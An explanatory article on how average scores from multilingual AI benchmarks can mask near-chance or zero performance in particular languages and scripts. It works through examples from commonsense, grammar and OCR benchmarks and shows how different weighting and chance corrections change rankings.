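# How average benchmark scores hide the languages a multilingual AI system fails on

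## What a multilingual benchmark score is made of

A multilingual benchmark is a fixed set of test items in several languages that researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers usually report one number, the average over all the languages. A system can have a high average and still be close to useless in one of them. For example, *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense with questions that more than 350 researchers wrote by hand. In its 2026 results, the best system overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged above 90% and answered every English question correctly. In Ekpeye, which perhaps 200,000 people speak in southern Nigeria, it scored 32% on questions with four possible answers, where random guessing would score 25%.

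An average of this kind is an *aggregate score*, one number that combines results from several languages, scripts or tasks. A *disaggregated report* gives the results separately for each language or script, beside the aggregate or instead of it. Artificial Analysis publishes both for its *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions. The firm gives each model one overall score (93.2% for the leader, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro) and, below it, lists scores for each of 16 languages from English to Burmese.

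### Where the test items come from

Some benchmarks are made by translating a single set of questions, usually from English. These benchmarks are *parallel*, meaning every language gets the same questions. For others, speakers of each language write new questions. *Global PIQA* has a set of each kind.

For the parallel set, two native English speakers wrote 109 four-choice questions, avoiding local dishes and customs. Gemini models translated them into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the output. The corrections averaged 25 characters per question across all languages and 274 in Ekpeye. Some questions did not work in every language. At least 25 of the varieties have a single verb for "melt" and "dissolve", which spoiled a question about sugar, and Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west. The organisers kept 103 questions, 101 of which are available in Ekpeye.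 Using the same questions makes scores comparable across languages. English and Ekpeye have almost the same set, so harder questions cannot explain a 68-point gap between their scores.

The native set has 100 two-choice items in each of 136 varieties, and about 60% of the items involve local food, customs or something else specific to the culture. It can expose weaknesses that translated questions miss. In Lingala, a language of the Congo basin, the best accuracy that any model reached was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the native ones, where guessing gives 50%. *Global PIQA* interprets the drop as a sign that models know the language better than the culture. That is plausible, but the native questions also vary a good deal in difficulty between languages, which may explain some of the drop.

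Translating a benchmark is more common than writing one in each language. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (NLP is natural language processing, the computer handling of human language). Of all the dataset-language pairs, 56% were translations from English, 36% were native and 8% were partly adapted. Translation saves work because one set of questions serves many languages. But it introduces "translationese", wording that no native speaker would come up with, and English assumptions about what is worth asking.

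### How an item gets its score

Multiple-choice questions are usually scored by *accuracy*, the share of items a system gets right. *Global PIQA* instructs the model to finish with a set phrase naming its chosen letter, and a program searches the response for that phrase. For models not trained to follow instructions, the program instead computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for the answer's length, and counts the item as correct if the right answer scores highest. An accuracy score means little unless the reader knows what guessing would give. A score of 55% is poor on two-choice items, where guessing gives 50%, but well above chance on four-choice items, where it gives 25%.

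Text recognition needs a different yardstick, because an output can be almost right. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into text, and its standard measure is the *character error rate* (CER):

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters the system replaced with the wrong character (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of characters in the true text. If the image shows "language" and the system returns "langage", one letter of eight is missing and the CER is 12.5%. Unlike with accuracy, a lower score is better.

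A system that adds enough junk can make more errors than there are characters in the text, which pushes the character error rate (CER) above 100%. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026), a test of OCR in 158 scripts, therefore caps the CER at 100%. It is also lenient in ignoring spaces and in keeping the best of four scores for each output (as it stands, reversed, in lower case, and without combining marks such as detached accents).

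Their main accuracy figure is *Acc@5*, the share of sentences that a system transcribes with a CER of 5% or less. A sentence of 60 characters passes with three errors and fails with four. Kargaran and colleagues chose this threshold because it corresponds to the yes-or-no question of whether a model can work in a given script at all. But a system with a CER of 6% on every sentence would have a respectable overall CER and an Acc@5 of zero.

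Translation is harder to mark, since a sentence has many good translations and the benchmark usually holds just one of them, the reference. The measure *chrF++*, which Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, introduced, counts how many short sequences the output and the reference have in common: runs of one to six characters, and runs of one or two words. Two percentages come out of the count. Precision (P) is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. After averaging each over all the sequence lengths, the formula combines them:

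chrF++ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R), with β = 2

Setting β to 2 gives recall twice the weight of precision, so omissions lower the score more than additions do. If the reference is "the cats slept" and the system writes "the cat slept", then, ignoring spaces, P is about 65%, R is about 59%, and the score is about 60 out of 100. A measure that compared only whole words would give "cat" no credit for resembling "cats". This partial credit matters a lot in languages that express much of their grammar through word endings.

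Popović checked the measure against human ratings of translations and found an average correlation of 0.585, compared with 0.574 for character sequences alone and 0.526 for a measure based on words. The gain is modest, and the ratings covered translation into only English and Russian. For Chinese, Popović used character sequences alone because it is not clear what counts as a Chinese word. Uppadhyay and colleagues argue more broadly that many common metrics were developed in English-centred research and can misjudge text in languages with many word forms or unsettled spelling, where two valid answers may look quite different.

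### From item scores to a headline number

A language's score is usually the plain average of its item scores. Combining the languages into one score requires deciding how much each one counts. A *per-item average* (also called a micro-average) pools all the items, so languages with more items count for more. A *per-language average* (or macro-average) averages the languages' scores, so each language counts equally.

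When every language has the same number of items, averaging over items and averaging over languages give the same score. *Global PIQA* cut every language to exactly 100 items, because contributors had sent in about 1,400 native items each for Hindi and Yoruba and barely 100 for many other languages. Kargaran and colleagues did not equalise their counts. Latin script supplies 4,000 of their 16,375 sentences, while most scripts have 100 or fewer. They average the sentences within each script, then the scripts within each of three *resource tiers* (groups sorted by how much digital text exists), and finally the three tiers. Each step is defensible, but the choice of weights can change the headline score by tens of points.

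A benchmark average can cover fewer languages than it has entries. The native set of *Global PIQA* has 136 entries but 113 distinct languages, because some regional varieties and scripts have their own entries. Thirteen of the entries are varieties of Arabic.

### Languages and scripts

A script is a writing system, such as Latin or Ethiopic. Hundreds of languages use Latin script, and some languages use several scripts. Kazakh, with about 16 million speakers, uses three. According to *KazakhOCR* (Gagnier, Gagnier and Kirubakaran, 2026), people write it in Cyrillic in Central Asia, in Latin script in Europe, America and Turkey, and in Arabic script in China, Afghanistan, Pakistan and Iran. Kazakhstan has been preparing an official Latin alphabet, but Radio Azattyk reported in September 2026 that the country's science ministry had set no date for adopting one.

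OCR error rates for Kazakh can vary widely between its three scripts. Gagnier and colleagues made images of Kazakh text in each script and gave 200 per script to three mid-sized AI models. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a character error rate (CER) of 5.3% in Cyrillic, 26.4% in Latin and 35.5% in Arabic script. When asked to name the language, it identified the Cyrillic text as Kazakh every time, but the Arabic-script text only about 1% of the time. Averaging the three error rates would give Kazakh a CER of 22.4%, which isn't accurate for readers of any of the scripts. The images are synthetic and the Latin text was transliterated from Cyrillic by machine, so the exact figures may not carry over to real documents. But the Arabic-script images were legible enough for Tesseract, an older OCR program not built on this kind of language model, to reach a much lower CER of 15.0%.

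The same split can appear in tests without images. Manipuri, a language of north-eastern India, appears in the native set of *Global PIQA* in both Bengali script and its own Meitei script. The best accuracy is 91% in Bengali script and 64% in Meitei script. The questions differ between the two, so script is only one possible reason for the gap.

### What "low-resource" means

A *low-resource language* has little digital text or labelled data to train and test a system on. Labelled data is text that people have marked with the answer a system should give, such as a sentence paired with its translation. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) gives the most familiar ranking. It sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how many labelled datasets each has in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages it has,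 as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

| Class | Name | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
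| 3 | Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

A low-resource language can have many speakers. Low-resource languages are smaller on average, since dividing the table's last two columns gives about 460,000 speakers per language in class 0 and about 360 million in class 5. But two billion people speak the languages of the bottom two classes. Joshi and colleagues open with two official national languages that they call X and Y, which have 29 million and 18 million native speakers. X has 2 million Wikipedia articles and Y has 5,500. The catalogues list 69 items with data in X and two with data in Y. *Global PIQA* uses the same classes, and its language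 list puts Telugu, which has some 80 million speakers in southern India, in class 1. Basque has under a million speakers but is in class 4 because it has more data.

The classes are a rough and ageing guide. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) criticises the reliance on annotated datasets from only a few repositories. Other researchers draw their tiers differently. Kargaran and colleagues, for example, sort scripts by their prevalence on the web, with Latin alone in the top tier.

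Language models do worse in languages with little data because they learn a language from examples. In training, a model learns to predict text and picks up the spellings, word forms and sentence patterns that appear often enough. In 2020, Joshi and colleagues estimated that competitive translation requires millions of sentence pairs and question answering around 100,000 examples. Pretraining on raw text has since reduced the need for labelled examples, but this does little for class 0 languages, which have hardly any raw text either.

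Models can make up part of the shortfall by applying what they have learned from one language to another, which works better when the languages have similar grammar. This transfer can also cause errors. Kargaran and colleagues found that an OCR model given Gujarati text may produce Devanagari, the script of Hindi, apparently because that is the closest script in its training data.

Scores broadly follow the classes. On the parallel questions of *Global PIQA*, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), Gemma 4 31B, averages 91% in classes 4 and 5 and 75% in classes 0 and 1. Individual languages follow the classes much less closely. Marwari and Idoma are both in class 0, but the best accuracy is 100% in Marwari and 37% in Idoma. Marwari is related to Hindi and uses the same script, while Idoma is a Nigerian language. Having a well-served relative does not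 guarantee a high score, however. Ekpeye, for example, belongs to the same branch as Igbo, in which the best accuracy on the same questions is 95%.

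## How an average can stay high while a language fails

Suppose a developer tests a question-answering system in ten languages. It answers 94% of the questions correctly in each of nine languages and 4% in the tenth, so its average is (9 × 94 + 4) / 10 = 85%. A second system that scores 85% in every language has the same average. Speakers of the tenth language can use only the second system, but they can't tell from the averages which system that is.

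An average depends only on the sum of the scores, not on how the points are spread across languages. If nine languages score 94% and a tenth scores 4%, the tenth is 90 points behind the others but lowers the average by only 9 points, to 85%. The effect of one failure shrinks as a benchmark covers more languages. In a test of 100 languages, the same failure would lower the average by 0.9 points, to 93.1%.

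### When some languages have more items

The 85% is a per-language average, which counts each language once. A per-item average can be higher. If the nine strong languages have 1,000 questions each and the weak one has 100, the system answers 8,464 of 9,100 questions correctly, or 93%. Raising the weak language's score to 94% would then raise the per-item average by only one point.

Real test sets are often uneven in this way because items are hardest to find in languages with little text. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, with fewer pairs for low-resource languages. The sentences in a pair differ in one word form, as in "the points system acts" and "the points system act", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The base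 version of Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, had a per-language average of 85.6%. The paper's item counts imply a per-item average of 92.7% for the same answers.

A software default may determine which average a reader sees. Chen and Jumelet ran their tests with the program lm-evaluation-harness, which uses the per-item average by default for a group of tests, according to its documentation page *groups and benchmarks*. They weighted the languages equally instead. *CommonLID* (2026), a test of programs that identify a text's language, does the same so that less-resourced languages count as much as the rest.

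Neither average is wrong, but they measure different things. The per-item average estimates how often the system correctly answers questions drawn from the whole pool. This is useful if the pool resembles what people will ask, but the size of each language's test set usually depends more on how much text its makers could find. The per-language average gives a language with 10,000 speakers the same weight as one with 100 million.

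*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) offers a compromise, weighting each language by its number of speakers raised to a power τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 all languages count equally, and at τ = 1 all speakers do. A speaker-weighted average can hide or reveal a failure, depending on how many people speak the weak language. In the ten-language test, this average is 93.1% if 1% of the speakers use the weak language and 58% if 40% do.

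### How many languages can fail under a given average

Someone who sees only the average can still work out how bad things could be. Write the scores as numbers between 0 and 1, call their mean m, and let p be the share of languages that score t or less. For a given p, the mean is highest when those languages all score exactly t and every other language scores 1. The real mean cannot exceed that:

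m ≤ p × t + (1 − p) × 1

Rearranging gives a limit on the share of weak languages:

p ≤ (1 − m) / (1 − t)

If scores run from 0 to 1, the average across languages is m, and a weak language is one that scores t or lower, then each weak language falls short of a perfect score by at least 1 − t. The average shortfall is 1 − m, so the share of languages that are weak can be at most (1 − m)/(1 − t).

A benchmark of 42 languages can have a mean score of 94% even if five of them fail, where failure means a score of 50% or less. The mean is 6 points below 100%, and each failing language is at least 50 points below, so at most 0.06 / 0.5 = 12% of the languages can fail, which is 5.04 of the 42. If five fail, the other 37 have to score almost exactly 100%.

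That is not very realistic. Even a strong system usually loses a few points, sometimes because the questions themselves are faulty (*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) traces some apparent gaps between languages to translation errors). If no language can score above some ceiling c, the same reasoning gives a tighter limit:

p ≤ (c − m) / (c − t)

With a ceiling of 98% on any language's score, at most 0.04 / 0.48, or 8.3%, of the 42 languages can fail, which means no more than three. With a ceiling of 95%, none can. These tighter limits hold only if no language scores above the ceiling, so a reader needs to know the highest language's score or have a good reason to assume a ceiling. In Chen and Jumelet's test, Gemma 4 averaged 98.9% over the seven languages with the most web text, so assuming a ceiling much below 99% would be a mistake there.

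**The number of failing languages is likely to be lower than the bound.** Gemma 4's average of 85.6% over 101 languages would allow 29 of them to score 50% or less. The true number is between eight and ten, since Chen and Jumelet report that 91 to 93 languages were above 50% for the largest model in each of the six families they tested. Reaching 29 would require scores clustered near 50% and 100%, but real scores tend to be spread across the range. Each item offers two choices, so guessing would score about 50%, and Gemma 4 did no better than that in at least eight languages despite its high average.

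### Comparing one average with another

Suppose the developer of the ten-language system releases an update that raises the score in each of the nine strong languages from 94% to 96% and lowers the score in the weak one from 4% to 0%. The average rises from 85% to 86.4%, so the developer can truthfully announce an improvement.

A model can have a higher average than another and still do much worse in its weakest language. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) re-examined published results for several models in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* On labelling words by part of speech, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and the older mBERT averaged 70.3, but XLM-R's lowest score in any language was 15.9, against 41.7 for mBERT.

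A model's average can rise without its weak languages getting worse. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) compared 13 models and variants after adjusting for the difficulty of each task and language. Successive OpenAI models up to GPT-4 became both better on average and more even across languages. But mBERT, which had a lower average than GPT-4, varied less between languages. A model's average, high or low, therefore doesn't show how evenly it performs across languages.

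The average depends on the choice of languages as much as on the scores. If the developer adds two hard languages to the original ten and the system scores 40% in both, the average drops from 85% to 77.5%, though the system has not changed. Dropping the weak language instead would raise the average to 94%. A developer who tests more widely can therefore look worse than one who doesn't, and two averages are comparable only if they cover the same languages.

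Averages can mislead even when they cover the same list of languages. *CommonLID* compares programs that each support a different set of languages, and a program scores zero in any language it doesn't support. This raises the averages of programs with wider coverage, although a narrower program may be more reliable for the languages it does cover. A list can also contain near-duplicates. For example, Arabic counts thirteen times in an average over the entries of *Global PIQA*'s native set. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) studies weights that resist this kind of repetition, and notes that there is no prior requirement for a benchmark, unlike an election, to treat every task equally.

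Uneven coverage can also make a language look better served than it is. Hu and colleagues used 1,364 published scores from 11 datasets, only one of which included Haitian Creole. That dataset is easy (GPT-4 scores 99.6 on it in English), so a plain average of the scores put Haitian Creole among the top ten languages. They then fitted a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a language effect, a task effect, a model effect and noise. Haitian Creole ranked 34th after they removed the task effect. Simply adding the effects is a rough assumption, since some tasks are harder in particular languages, but the rankings hardly changed when they removed the outliers.

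Finally, two systems can change places when the weights change. Here is the original system beside an invented competitor that is a little worse in the nine strong languages and much better in the tenth:

| System | Nine languages, 1,000 items each | Tenth language, 100 items | Per-language average | Per-item average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 4% | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| Competitor | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 89.7% |

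The competitor has the higher average if every language counts equally, but the original does if every item counts equally. The ranking cannot change this way when one system matches or beats the other in every language, because that system leads under any weighting. But such leads are less common than one would expect from a table of averages. In one set of nine tasks that Choudhury and Deshpande reviewed, the model Unicoder had the highest average on seven, but it matched or beat its rivals in every language on only three of those. On the other four, its lead depended on how much each language counted. Choudhury and Deshpande found that researchers generally used equal weights without giving a reason.

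The choice of languages can also weight an average. In *Average Is Not Enough*, Pikuliak and Šimko (2023) re-examined a published comparison of methods for finding names in text in 41 languages. A method trained on several other languages averaged 64.5, while one trained only on a small amount of data in the language itself averaged 62.1. The first method was ahead only in a cluster of related or neighbouring European languages, and every non-European language did better with the second. Germanic, Italic and Slavic languages made up 55% of the list, so the average largely reflected how well the methods worked for them. Giving each language family equal weight would probably narrow the gap and might reverse it. Pikuliak and Šimko say they picked this comparison because the bias was unusually plain, so it doesn't show how often such bias occurs.

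### When guessing earns points

A system with no ability in a language scores close to zero when it has to write its own answers, but it gets 25% by guessing on four-choice questions, which can look like partial success. If a system scores 94% in nine languages and 25% in the tenth, its average is 87.1%. That is higher than in the original example, even though the system fails just as completely in the tenth language.

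Guessing also lets a system fail in more languages with the same average. A mean of 94% over 42 languages can include up to two languages at 0% on a test with written answers, three at 25% on a four-choice test, or five at 50% on a two-choice test. Guessing alone would be expected to produce about these scores, so the system may have no ability in any of these languages.

The usual remedy is to rescale the scores so that guessing earns zero. For a score of x% on four-choice questions, the rescaled score is

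(x − 25) / 75

After correcting for a chance level of 25%, a score of 25% becomes 0, 40% becomes 20%, and 100% stays at 100%. The 32% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in Ekpeye becomes about 9%. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives the general formula, (a − b) / (1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the chance level. It defines b as the accuracy of the best constant answer, which can be higher than that of blind guessing. For example, if 40% of the correct answers are B, a system that always picks B scores 40%.

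If every language has the same chance level, rescaling doesn't change the rankings, since it stretches all the scores equally. It matters more when an average mixes questions with different numbers of options. A score of 55% rescales to 40% on four-choice items but only 10% on two-choice items. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, rescales each question separately because the number of options varies. The chance level can also differ between languages within one test. In the financial exam questions of *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (2026), random guessing would give 25.0% in Hindi and 27.5% in Arabic.

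The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, used to combine raw scores. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* introduced rescaled scores, which run from 0 for random guessing up to the maximum.

Adjusting scores for guessing can make a gap between languages look much larger. In Chen and Jumelet's two-choice test, Gemma 4 averaged 98.9% in the best-resourced tier of languages and 68.6% in the lowest, a gap of about 30 points. Guessing alone would score 50%. If scores are rescaled so that 50% becomes 0% and 100% stays the same, the averages become 98% and 37%, and the gap doubles to about 60 points.

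A floor can hide changes as well as failures, because accuracy that is already near chance has little room to fall. Chen and Jumelet tested assistant models in two ways, by comparing the probabilities the models gave the two sentences and by asking the models outright which one was correct. With the smallest Gemma 3 model, asking outright lowered accuracy by 23 points in the best-resourced languages and by 3.5 points in the least-resourced. The model was close to guessing in the least-resourced languages under both methods, so the small drop there doesn't show that the method of testing hardly matters for those languages.

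Some evaluators leave out tests that are too hard for their models. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which compares sets of training data, excludes tests on which its trained models are indistinguishable from random guessing. This makes sense for comparing training data, since such tests add mostly noise. But if evaluators applied the same rule to the languages in a report, they would remove the languages the system fails on and raise the average.

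### What an average is good for

Even with these problems, an average is worth publishing because it turns many scores into one ranking. Without it, someone choosing between 20 systems tested in 100 languages would have 2,000 scores to read. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that the plain mean is still the default in many well-known test suites, despite long-standing criticism.

An average is also less noisy than the scores that go into it. If a system gets 85% on 100 questions in one language, the standard error (the typical error from the choice of test questions) is about 3.6 points. For the average of ten such languages, it is about 1.1 points. In Chen and Jumelet's test of 101 languages, the standard error of the average was never more than 0.5 points. An improvement too small to detect in any one language can therefore show up clearly in the average.

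A precise average can still be far from the scores in individual languages. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) measured how much four models' question-answering scores varied within and between 12 languages. Repeating the test within a language, with fresh answers and resampled questions, typically moved a model's score by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points. Most of the differences between languages were therefore real, and averaging discards that information.

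A ranking with a small standard error may be less reliable for a different set of languages than its error bars suggest. Sälevä and colleagues compared six versions of models that find names in text, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. The best was ahead of the runner-up by 2.4 standard errors, which most researchers would call a significant difference. When they repeatedly drew ten of the datasets at random, the lead shrank to about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

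An average also counts a point gained in one language the same as a point gained in any other. In the ten-language test, raising the nine strong languages by one point each adds 0.9 points to the per-language average, and so does raising the weak language from 4% to 13%. A developer who wants a better average will naturally work on whichever is easier. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* finds that the best way to top a ranking based on the mean is to train on the datasets with the largest possible gains until the total is enough. A failed language has the most points to gain, but developers may not be able to gain them if the language has almost no training data.

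Reporting an average for each resource tier is a partial solution. *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports such averages for models that translate Chinese text in images into seven languages. Claude 3.7 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o when translating into English (57.8 against 57.1), but lower in the bottom tier (45.7 against 49.4). A test in English alone would have favoured the model that was worse for the bottom-tier languages as a group.

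A tier's score is still an average, so it can hide a failed language too. The bottom tier in that test consists of Arabic, Hindi and Russian, although Joshi and colleagues put Russian in their second-highest class. In Chen and Jumelet's lowest tier, Gemma 4 averages 68.6% across 36 languages with a standard deviation of 22 points, so some languages score far below the average and others far above.

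## Text recognition: a worked case across 158 scripts

*GlotOCR Bench* tests OCR in 158 scripts. The best system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a headline score of 61.9% but scored 0% in 130 of the scripts. Kargaran and colleagues also report results for each script, so readers can work out how the 61.9% arose and what other ways of averaging the same answers would give.

### How the test works

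The text comes mainly from GlotLID, a collection covering 2,102 combinations of language and script. Kargaran and colleagues preferred sentences of 30 to 100 characters. For rarer scripts, they added text from Wiktionary, Wikisource, web crawls and reference sites on writing systems. For these scripts they also converted some text from one script into another, and used single words when they ran out of sentences. They did not fill the gaps with random strings of characters, because those aren't language.

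Of the 16,375 sentences, 4,000 are in Latin script. Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari and Han (Chinese characters) have 400 each, another 85 scripts have 100 each, and the remaining 68 have fewer.

A program then drew each sentence as an image, in a font picked at random from the Google Fonts listed as supporting all its characters. Some fonts were listed as supporting characters they could not draw, so the researchers tested for this and inspected ten images per script by eye. Every sentence has two images. The clean one shows the text on a white background, tilted by at most one degree. The degraded one imitates an old document, with paper texture, faded ink, warping and compression damage.

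The 14 systems are Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and twelve open-weight models, most of them built for OCR. Each received an image and a request to transcribe it without commentary. The main measure, Acc@5, is the share of sentences transcribed with a CER of 5% or less. A second measure, script accuracy, is the share of outputs in the right script, whether or not the text is correct.

The high-resource tier contains only Latin. The middle tier contains nine scripts: Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Han, Japanese, Hangul (Korean), Greek, Hebrew and Thai. The low-resource tier contains the other 148.

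### Four averages of the same answers

Gemini's Acc@5 was 95.3% in Latin, 82.7% on average in the middle tier and 7.7% on average in the low tier. The headline is the mean of these three numbers:

(95.3 + 82.7 + 7.7) / 3 = 61.9%

Latin therefore makes up a third of the score, each middle-tier script 1/27, and each low-tier script 1/444. Gemini scores 19% in Ethiopic, the script of Amharic. Raising that to 100% would add less than 0.2 points to the headline score, the same as an improvement of about half a point in Latin.

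Kargaran and colleagues publish only the first of the following figures. The other three are calculations from their per-script results.

| Way of averaging Gemini's Acc@5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three tiers | 61.9% |
| Per sentence | 40.8% |
| Per script | 12.5% |
| Median script | 0% |

The per-sentence average is about 41%, because Gemini transcribed about 6,670 of the 16,375 sentences well enough to pass. Latin supplies 24% of the sentences but 57% of the passes. The per-script average, which counts every script equally, is only 12.5%, because one script scored 95.3%, nine averaged 82.7%, and the other 148 averaged 7.7%. The median, the middle score when the scripts are ranked, is 0%, because 130 of the 158 scripts scored zero.

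Error rates show the same pattern. Gemini's published mean character error rate is 27.7%, which suggests it gets roughly a quarter of the characters wrong, but its average per script is 74%.

The per-script average estimates how well Gemini would do on a script drawn at random from the list, which few people need to know. The 95.3% figure is more relevant to a library with mostly Latin-script books, and the 19% figure to one with Amharic books.

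The averages are easy to confuse. Kargaran and colleagues describe the 7.7% as failure on 92% of low-resource sentences, but 7.7% is an average over scripts, and Gemini failed on 89% of the sentences. The difference is small within the low tier, but over the whole benchmark, confusing the two averages would turn 12.5% into 40.8%.

### What the low-resource average hides

Reporting the tiers separately is clearly better than reporting only the headline score, because a low-tier average of 7.7% shows that something is badly wrong. But no script in that tier scores close to 7.7%. Gemini scores 60% or more on 12 of them, including Tamil (99%), Gujarati (98%) and Armenian (97%), and these 12 account for 89% of the points in the tier's average. It scores between 1% and 32% on another six and zero on the other 130.

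In most scripts with a score of zero, the CER is well above the 5% cutoff. Gemini's mean CER in the low tier is 79%. Given its pass rates in the 18 scripts where it had any success, its CER in the other 130 must average between 84% and 90%.

Gemini's per-script scores break sharply inside the low tier, between scripts it reads well and scripts it can't read at all. Kargaran and colleagues place the break between the middle and low tiers, and suggest that a model either has had enough training exposure to a script or has not. The scores support the idea of a threshold, but not one between those tiers. Gemini does better in all 12 of the low-tier scripts it reads well than in Arabic (58.8%), which is in the middle tier, and better in Tamil than in Latin. The tiers reflect how common each script is on the web, which is only a rough guide to what was in a model's training data.

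Three systems share the top low-tier score of 7.7%: Gemini and two related open-weight models, dots.ocr and dots.mocr. A reader who saw only the tiers would take them to be equally good at low-resource scripts. Here are Gemini and dots.ocr in seven of those scripts:

| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 99% | 88% |
| Odia | 82% | 0% |
| Malayalam | 81% | 35% |
| Khmer | 28% | 6% |
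| Tibetan | 19% | 76% |
| Ethiopic | 19% | 65% |
| Thaana | 0% | 69% |
| Average of all 148 low-tier scripts | 7.7% | 7.7% |

An archive in the Maldives, where people write Dhivehi in the Thaana script, could get some use out of dots.ocr but none out of Gemini. For an archive in the Indian state of Odisha, the reverse is true. Gemini reaches 60% in 21 scripts, dots.ocr in 22, and at least one of the two in 25.

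### Two systems that change places

The choice of average can also determine which system ranks higher. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and olmOCR-2 are open-weight OCR models. The first four rows below are published figures, and the last two are calculated from the per-script results.

| Acc@5 | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | olmOCR-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| Middle tier | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Low tier | 2.0% | 0.3% |
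| Mean of the three tiers | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Per sentence | 26.9% | 30.5% |
| Per script | 5.1% | 4.5% |

olmOCR-2 is eight points ahead on the mean of the tiers and slightly behind on the per-script average. PaddleOCR's advantage comes almost entirely from three scripts: Tamil (98% against 4%), Telugu (81% against 0%) and Tibetan (81% against 0%). A low-tier script counts for 1/158 of the per-script average but only 1/444 of the tier mean, so these wins are worth nearly three times as much in the first as in the second.

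PaddleOCR has the higher per-script average, but olmOCR-2 scores higher in ten scripts and PaddleOCR in only six. Both score zero in the remaining 142.

An Indian agency with documents in Hindi and Tamil would get little use from the argument over which system is ahead. PaddleOCR scores 1% in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and 98% in Tamil, while olmOCR-2 scores 71.5% in Devanagari and 4% in Tamil. Neither system can handle both languages alone, but the agency might manage by using olmOCR-2 for Hindi and PaddleOCR for Tamil.

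PaddleOCR's 1% score in Devanagari needs careful interpretation. Its output for Devanagari images was in Devanagari 99.8% of the time, so it was evidently attempting the right script. An earlier version also did much better on a different measure. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) reports an edit distance (the share of the text that needs correcting) of 0.097 in Devanagari and 0.043 in Tamil for that version. A system that gets about one character in ten wrong will fail nearly every sentence at a 5% threshold, while one that gets one in 25 wrong can pass most of them. The versions and documents differ, so this may not be the whole explanation, but it shows how a pass mark can turn a difference of a few points in error rate into scores of 98% and 1%. Publishing each script's CER beside its Acc@5 would let readers see whether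 a system narrowly missed the threshold or failed completely.

### Languages that share a script

A script's score is itself an average over languages. Kargaran and colleagues break the results down by language for the Latin, Cyrillic, Devanagari and Arabic scripts. In Latin script, most systems score above 90% on the median language, but every system scores far lower on some languages. Some errors come from letters that English doesn't have, such as the Icelandic þ, which systems often read as p.

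Arabic script has the widest spread and the lowest scores of the four. The systems nearly always answer in Arabic script, yet the best Acc@5 is only 63%. Kargaran and colleagues attribute this to letters that look alike, optional marks and the many ways languages have adapted the script.

Lakota, a Native American language, uses Latin script with added marks. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) tested six systems on archive pages in Lakota. Text Titan II, a commercial model from Transkribus, did best, with a character error rate of 15.7%. dots.ocr had 18.1%, compared with its 1.6% for Latin script in *GlotOCR Bench*. Some of that difference must come from the archive pages, which are harder to read than clean images. But most of the errors were missing marks on letters that the systems had otherwise read correctly, so the language's spelling is as much a problem as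 the condition of the paper.

Even within one language, the best model can depend on the script. In the Kazakh test by Gagnier and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a much lower CER than Llama 3.2 11B in Cyrillic (5.3% against 18.2%) but a higher one in Latin script (26.4% against 21.6%). A user could not have identified the better model for Kazakh in Latin script from a score for Kazakh or for Latin script alone.

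An OCR system can look much better when its error rate is averaged over languages instead of scripts. Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Mobilizing the Archive*, needed a system to read old grammars and dictionaries. To choose one, they made PDFs from FLORES, a set of sentences translated into more than 200 languages, and averaged each system's CER over the languages. dots.ocr had the lowest average, 5.7%. In *GlotOCR Bench*, the same model's CER averaged over scripts is 78%.

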